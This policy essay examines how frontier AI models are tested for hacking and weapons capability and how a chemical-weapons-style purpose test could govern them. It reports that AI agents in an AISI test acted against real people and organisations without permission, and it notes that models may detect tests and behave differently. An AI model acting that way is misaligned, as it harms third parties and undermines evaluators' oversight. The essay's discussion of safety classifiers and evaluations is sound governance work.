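GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) presumably refers to the fastest run, since five hours is far below the model's median.

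AISI had expected the network to resist AI models "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). A model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time only eight months earlier (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most companies use. A mistake in its configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

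Other features of the testing may have made the danger look smaller than it is. The models worked alone, and AISI acknowledged that a human guide, better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

On balance, the test strongly supports the claim that these models can break into a reasonably well-protected network on their own when nobody is actively defending it. It does not establish that they could break into a particular bank. One simulated network is also not enough to determine whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical rating, which depends on many real-world systems.

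Tests on real products fill part of the gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, includes a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none at the highest level, called Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent, and also none of the Elite ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so how difficult people find a challenge is an imperfect guide to how well a model will do on it.

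Software tests are safe only if the isolation holds. In July 2026, AISI ran a different hacking challenge 122 times with open internet access. In 10 runs, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. In October it described security changes to its tests and said it still had work to do. Software testers can at least disconnect a network from the internet before they begin, but biologists who make a new pathogen have to handle it.

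### Effort, tools and safeguards

Testers often limit the number of tokens, or small units of text, that a model may use, and the same model can pass or fail a test depending on that limit. For a February 2026 estimate, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that under this limit, the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3 percent of the way through, and the testers would have recorded a failure.

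A general-purpose model that is poor at designing proteins may be able to operate a specialised model that is good at it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that already do some protein design work this way, which helps both inexperienced users and experts. Testers therefore need to examine the two kinds of model together.

Test results also depend on how well people use the model. In the computer-based biology trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. People more familiar with AI would probably get more out of the same models.

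Safeguards change the result in the other direction. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can get from a model, while a test with safeguards off shows what the model could do if somebody stole it or bypassed the safeguards. Developers need both results, but a capability rating should depend on the test without safeguards. Otherwise a company could rate a model as harmless because of its filters, then use that rating to justify removing them. Filters can also be weak. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards of the time.

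### What a failed test is worth

Each of these choices can hide an ability that a model has, so a failure is much weaker evidence than a single verified success, which proves that the model can do the task. The model may have failed only because the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor operator, or because it detected the test and behaved differently.

Testers can also draw only limited conclusions from failures, because a model may fail by chance. If a model fails all 12 of its runs, testers cannot confidently rule out a success rate of 22 percent, since a model with that rate would fail 12 runs in a row about 5 percent of the time. An attacker who ran such a model ten times would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a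 run, that would cost around $50,000, which a government institute can afford. Laboratory trials are harder to extend, because each additional result takes another person eight weeks.

Developers should therefore check whether even the greatest ability consistent with the evidence falls below the threshold, because they will never get proof that an ability is absent. If a company had decided beforehand that only a fivefold increase in novices' success would be dangerous, Hong and colleagues' upper estimate of 2.6 would support a lower rating for the models they tested. The finding of "no significant difference" alone would not, because the trial was too small.

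Testers must set conditions that favour the model. They should remove its safeguards, connect it to the best specialised tools, give it a skilled operator and spend at least as much as a serious attacker would. If the model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, they have not found the limit of its ability.

Testers also need to know that success was possible. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy became more informative once two other models had succeeded, because their success showed that the network could be penetrated. In biology, testers can ask human experts to do the same stand-in task. If the experts fail too, the model's failure is very little evidence about its abilities.

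The people who benefit from a lower rating should not design the whole test. Outside testers' access varies by company, and the company often decides what they may examine, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Pannu and colleagues want developers to set thresholds and decide how to respond to results before testing, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. Even a well-supported rating applies only to one model with the tools available at the time, and a new design tool could make the rating obsolete.

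By these standards, biology tests like those OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra cannot justify a low rating for novel chemical weapons. Safe stand-in tasks in chemistry would help, such as designing a harmless molecule with a specified effect and having a laboratory make it. The OPCW working group on AI has recommended regular technical assessments of automated chemistry and "targeted exercises to explore real-world use cases". These could provide some of the missing evidence.

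## Applying a purpose test to AI models, users and outputs

Tests and capability thresholds deal with what a model could do for anyone, whereas the general purpose criterion is based on what someone intends.

### Whether a general model can have a purpose

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to judge. A developer who sells an assistant to millions of people almost always sincerely intends it for peaceful work. A law that copied the treaty's wording would treat any model that could help a poisoner as a weapon, unless its holder meant it for a permitted purpose. Every commercial assistant would pass, however dangerous. Without that exception, every capable assistant would fail, including those that chemists use to develop medicines. Either way, the purpose test would not help a developer decide whether to release a model.

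Models also differ physically from chemicals. Chlorine used as a weapon can no longer be used to clean water, so a diverted cylinder leaves a gap in the stock records. A model can help a poisoner and remain just as available to everyone else. A user may also form a hostile plan years after the developer has made every decision about the model.

Chlorine has no single purpose either, so the Convention applies its purpose test to what a particular holder intends to do with particular cylinders. People also reveal a purpose when they adapt an AI model for a task, decide who may use it, or ask it for something. The treaty uses other criteria alongside purpose, including design for shells and capacity for some factories.

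The decision to release a general model has to depend mostly on capability tests, as the argument against purpose holds. The reply is correct for most of what happens after release, because a toxicologist and a poisoner who use the same model differ only in their purposes, and a capability test gives the same result for both.

### Models made or adapted for a crime

Britain's criminal law already applies a purpose test to AI models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children, or to possess or supply one made or adapted for that purpose. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers a downloaded model as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

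This wording resembles the Convention's rule for munitions, which covers only those "specifically designed" to release poison. An ordinary image model is outside the offence even if somebody misuses it. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets people who optimise existing models, for example by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. British law already banned abuse images, but it did not ban models optimised to make them.

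The offence does not depend on a list of banned models or a test of how well a model works, so it covers a new technique as soon as somebody uses it for this purpose. Its exceptions work like the Convention's permitted purposes, and protect the intelligence agencies, the online safety regulator, Ofcom, and people who are preventing or investigating crime. A minister can authorise other organisations to test such models. Someone who possesses or supplies one can escape conviction by proving that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. The accused has to prove each of these defences, so a researcher who studies such models without authorisation takes a serious risk.

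Courts have had little chance to interpret any of this. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers set a date. The law firm DWF reports in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the first provisions came into force on 29 June and that the rest will follow in stages. In late August the official text of the Act still marked the offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Work on related offences covering tools for making fake intimate images was further along by October, when the Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

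A similar offence for chemical weapons would be useful but harder to apply. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to generate abuse images, so a model optimised for them is strong evidence of its maker's purpose. But many people have good reasons to predict which molecules are toxic, so the maker of a poison-designing model could claim to be developing detectors or antidotes. The disputes over sleeping gas show how broadly a government can interpret an exception. The offence would also not cover a poisoner who used an ordinary AI assistant without adapting it.

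### One model for two kinds of customer

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says that Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

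A test of the underlying model's abilities could not distinguish Fable from Mythos, just as a chemist could not distinguish the waterworks' chlorine from the depot's. The difference is who uses the model and for what declared work. Vetting users and their work therefore lets the company give a vaccine researcher help that it withholds from the public, which a capability threshold cannot do. This matters a good deal to biologists, because the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 blocked almost all their questions.

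Vetting also lets a company use evidence from outside the conversation. But like the customer checks for DNA orders, it can miss a qualified person with a private grudge, because it mostly judges organisations rather than the individuals making the requests. A state laboratory with excellent credentials would probably pass too, while an honest chemist at a pesticide company might not fit either of the fields that Anthropic names.

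### A classifier that looks for hostile purposes

Developers can also judge the purpose of each request, using classifiers that flag dangerous conversations. An early set of rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) started from the treaty's lists, marking a conversation as harmful if it concerned a Schedule 1 chemical and covered certain topics, such as production or storage. The paper found that adding a second set of rules, with examples of harmless subjects, could significantly improve the classifiers.

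In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues gave a classifier instructions much closer to the general purpose criterion. The classifier must answer yes if a conversation links toxic chemicals or their precursors to hostile use, and no if the chemistry is "clearly" for purposes that the Convention permits and the conversation contains no guidance for an attack. The instructions name no chemicals, so as written they cover poisons that have not been invented yet.

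They are stricter than the treaty in one respect, because practical guidance for an attack counts as harmful whatever the user's reason. A laboratory that tests gas masks might often run into this rule, although the Convention permits its work. The strictness is sensible for a public service, because a classifier cannot check what users claim about their jobs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, has example rules that treat "authorized penetration testing" as harmless. In such testing, experts attack a system with its owner's permission, but nothing in a conversation can prove that the owner agreed. A company that has vetted the customer can at least compare the claim with what it knows about them.

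It is also unclear how well He and colleagues' classifier would recognise an unscheduled poison. They generated its training examples from the rules in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which start with Schedule 1, and took the harmful test conversations from the same project. So although the instructions follow the general purpose criterion, the examples largely follow the schedules.

The researchers also built a much smaller detector that reads the numbers a model computes internally. On a measure that focuses on low false-alarm rates, it scored 76 percent in chemistry, compared with 66 percent for the classifier. It flags a conversation only after several suspicious passages, because a single alarming word is often harmless. Even so, it did worse on long professional discussions full of technical terms, which are common among chemists.

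### Why most flags would be wrong

False alarms matter so much because few requests come from poisoners. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct.

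The same classifier would look nearly perfect in a laboratory test. The chemical test set from He and colleagues contained 895 harmful conversations and 3,127 harmless ones. With these illustrative error rates, the classifier would raise about 850 correct flags and 3 false ones, so more than 99 percent of its flags would be correct. When only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, at least half the flags would be correct only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about 1 harmless request in 105,000. To be confident of that accuracy, testers would need to run it on more than 300,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

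A company's reasonable responses to a flag depend on these numbers. It can refuse one answer on weak evidence, because a mistaken refusal does little harm to an innocent user. It should not report someone to the police when the flag has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. Refusals also add up if they fall on the same people. If chemists make 1 percent of all requests but account for half the false alarms, the classifier blocks about 5 percent of their requests.

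A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose human reviewers confirm 95 percent of the harmful flagged requests and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the harmless ones. They would confirm about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the confirmed requests would be harmful. At five minutes a flag, the review would take about 840 hours for every 10 million requests. The review would help much less if the same technical vocabulary misled both the classifier and the reviewers.

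### What could replace types and quantities

A purpose test for AI needs evidence comparable to a chemical's type and quantity. Otherwise it depends on what people say about themselves, or on circumstantial evidence after an attack, as at Douma.

Training data is the closest equivalent to the type of a chemical. A model trained on abuse images was plainly not made for ordinary photos. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes a Chinese-made dataset for teaching a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, which has no obvious civilian use. In chemistry, the data reveals less about purpose, because a company needs to know which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them.

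Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task, can be better evidence of purpose because it shows what somebody chose to change. A reversed setting like the one in the MegaSyn experiment would also justify asking why it was changed, although in that case there was a good reason. Removing safeguards is ambiguous too. He and colleagues did protective work with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that had not been trained to refuse, using it to write harmful examples for their detector.

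The number of queries is a poor substitute for the quantity of a chemical, because a poisoner may need only one good answer, while a drug company may generate thousands of molecules in a morning. Flag counts are more useful when someone compares them with the user's declared work. With the false-alarm rates in the example above, and assuming that false alarms are independent, a chemist would get at least three flags in ten harmless requests about once in 90 sets of ten. Anyone else would do so less than once in 60 million sets. Neither figure is realistic, because people ask related questions, so false alarms are not independent. But three flags are still much stronger evidence against somebody with no reason to discuss toxic chemicals.

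Such counts require someone to keep and examine records of private conversations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier security agreements had to balance transparency against secrecy, and that the United States rejected one way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies and their customers would very likely raise the same objection.

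A link to a laboratory is probably the best evidence. An assistant that can send instructions to synthesis equipment is closer to a weapon than one that can only write, much as chlorine is more suspicious next to empty shells. The Convention's original test applies again only after the laboratory has made the poison, because only then is there an amount to measure.

Computing power is the only candidate that officials could count as easily as tonnes of a chemical. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend limits on computing power as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. Officials can apply such a limit before a model exists, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit obsolete, and suggest that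 experts revise the limit using broad tests of ability.

That is a reasonable case for slowing down the most powerful general models, which is their aim. But computing power is a poor substitute for types and quantities, because the amount used in training doesn't show whether a model fits its stated purpose. Gupta and Reddie add that small models can be effective weapons. They report that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware.

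### Defining weaponisation by its effects

In a proposal published in January 2026, Gupta and Reddie combine purpose with capability. They define AI weaponisation as the intentional use, or the "objective immediate capability", of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict. The definition also covers systems that materially help with either.

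They include capability because intent is "difficult to prove and insufficient for prevention". A system that can design new pathogens, or attacks on unknown software flaws, therefore qualifies regardless of what its developer intended. To protect ordinary research, they require the harm to be immediate or achievable with "low-resource modifications". A model for monitoring crops does not qualify if it would need substantial retraining to find military targets.

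This definition covers new weapons well, including small specialised models that a limit on computing power would miss. The two scholars want intent to separate a terrorist from a toxicology researcher, but the word "or" makes capability alone enough, so the researcher's good intentions no longer make any difference. Under the Convention, by contrast, the holder's purpose can exclude a toxic chemical from the definition of a chemical weapon. MegaSyn would probably count as weaponised even while it was designing medicines, because reversing its treatment of toxicity took very little effort. The reference to asymmetric advantage extends the scholars' definition further, to software for military logistics.

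This definition would be far too broad as a ban, but Gupta and Reddie mainly want to use it to decide which systems need testing, disclosure or export controls, where breadth is less harmful. Its other weakness is that it sets no figure for "low-resource". A change that takes a specialist team a month this year might take an AI agent an afternoon next year, so a lawful model could become weaponised under the definition without being modified.

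They would measure capability with continually updated tests under a US government standards body, independent of the companies. For chemistry, testers would ask a model for a new toxic molecule and score its predicted toxicity, novelty and ease of manufacture. This is a better test than asking what the model knows about nerve agents, though the scores would still only be predictions.

### A two-part definition

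A rule closer to the Convention would keep purpose and fit as separate conditions and use a list only to decide what to check. The wording below is an illustration.

> Under the general clause, nobody may make, adapt, supply or use an AI system in order to create or use a chemical or biological weapon, or to attack computer systems without permission. The clause also requires anyone who controls a system that could substantially help with this to ensure that its abilities, safeguards and users fit a permitted purpose. A technical body publishes a list of examples of such systems, and anyone who controls a listed system must declare it and submit it for testing. The general clause applies whether or not a system is on the list.

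The opening sentence works like the British offence. Its duty to ensure a fit replaces the test of types and quantities, and a person can breach it without hostile intent. The reference to chemical weapons brings in the general purpose criterion, as it does in the Beijing statement. A technical body could revise the list of examples in weeks and remove any that had become harmless. Permitted purposes would include peaceful work and protection, and any exception for policing would be written as narrowly as possible.

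| System | Under the general clause | On the list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity model at a drug company | Lawful while the company uses it to avoid toxic drugs and controls access; unlawful if someone uses it to choose a poison | Yes, if it can propose new toxic molecules |
| Protein designer | Lawful for work on vaccines and antidotes; doubtful if anyone at all can use its most dangerous functions | Yes, if tests show that it can redesign toxins |
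| General assistant | The developer's purpose is lawful, so the result depends on safeguards and vetting | Yes, above a capability threshold |
| Copy fine-tuned to help poisoners | Unlawful as soon as someone adapts it for that purpose | Makes no difference |

The fine-tuned copy is the easiest case. A prosecutor would only have to show why somebody made it, not that it worked well, and the training data might prove the purpose. The toxicity model shows why the fit condition is needed. The researchers who ran MegaSyn in reverse had a peaceful purpose and kept the molecules to themselves, so they would comply. If they had posted all 40,000 structures online as a warning, their purpose would still have been peaceful, but they would have given the structures to people whose purposes they could not know.

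The draft still needs capability thresholds for the general assistant, because someone has to decide whether a model could "substantially help", using the same imperfect tests as before. But crossing the threshold only brings duties to declare the model and control its use, so a mistaken result would not by itself make a useful product illegal or a dangerous use lawful.

### Open weights and harm that nobody intends

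The draft works badly for open-weight models, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model and anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot vet those users, read their conversations or stop them from removing a classifier. The only check left after release is criminal law, which can be used against a poisoner only if investigators find them.

Some safeguards still work after fine-tuning if the company hosts the model. He and colleagues fine-tuned models to read text in simple ciphers and found that a detector trained on the original model still worked. In the best case, the detector scored a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a harmless one almost 99 percent of the time. But it offers no protection when people run the model on their own computers and choose not to use the detector.

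A regulator could treat publishing a model's weights as supplying the model to everyone, including the most dangerous person likely to want it. The fit condition would then set a capability threshold above which a model's weights could not be published. This seems the right reading for a system that would substantially help someone make a weapon, since nobody can recall the copies. But it would hinder safety research that needs access to a model's internal workings, such as the experiments He and colleagues ran on the open models Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The protein designer in the table would be a hard case, because many scientists depend on free design tools.

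A purpose test also doesn't help when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. When AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations during a test, the institute was trying to measure risk, so the general clause would have treated its work as lawful. Likewise, under the Convention, a waterworks that leaks chlorine over a town has not used a chemical weapon, and governments deal with such leaks through safety law. AI developers should also have duties to test and contain their systems and to report accidents, whatever anyone intended. A company that released agents it knew sometimes behaved this way would be reckless even without a hostile purpose, and the law should be able to punish it for that.
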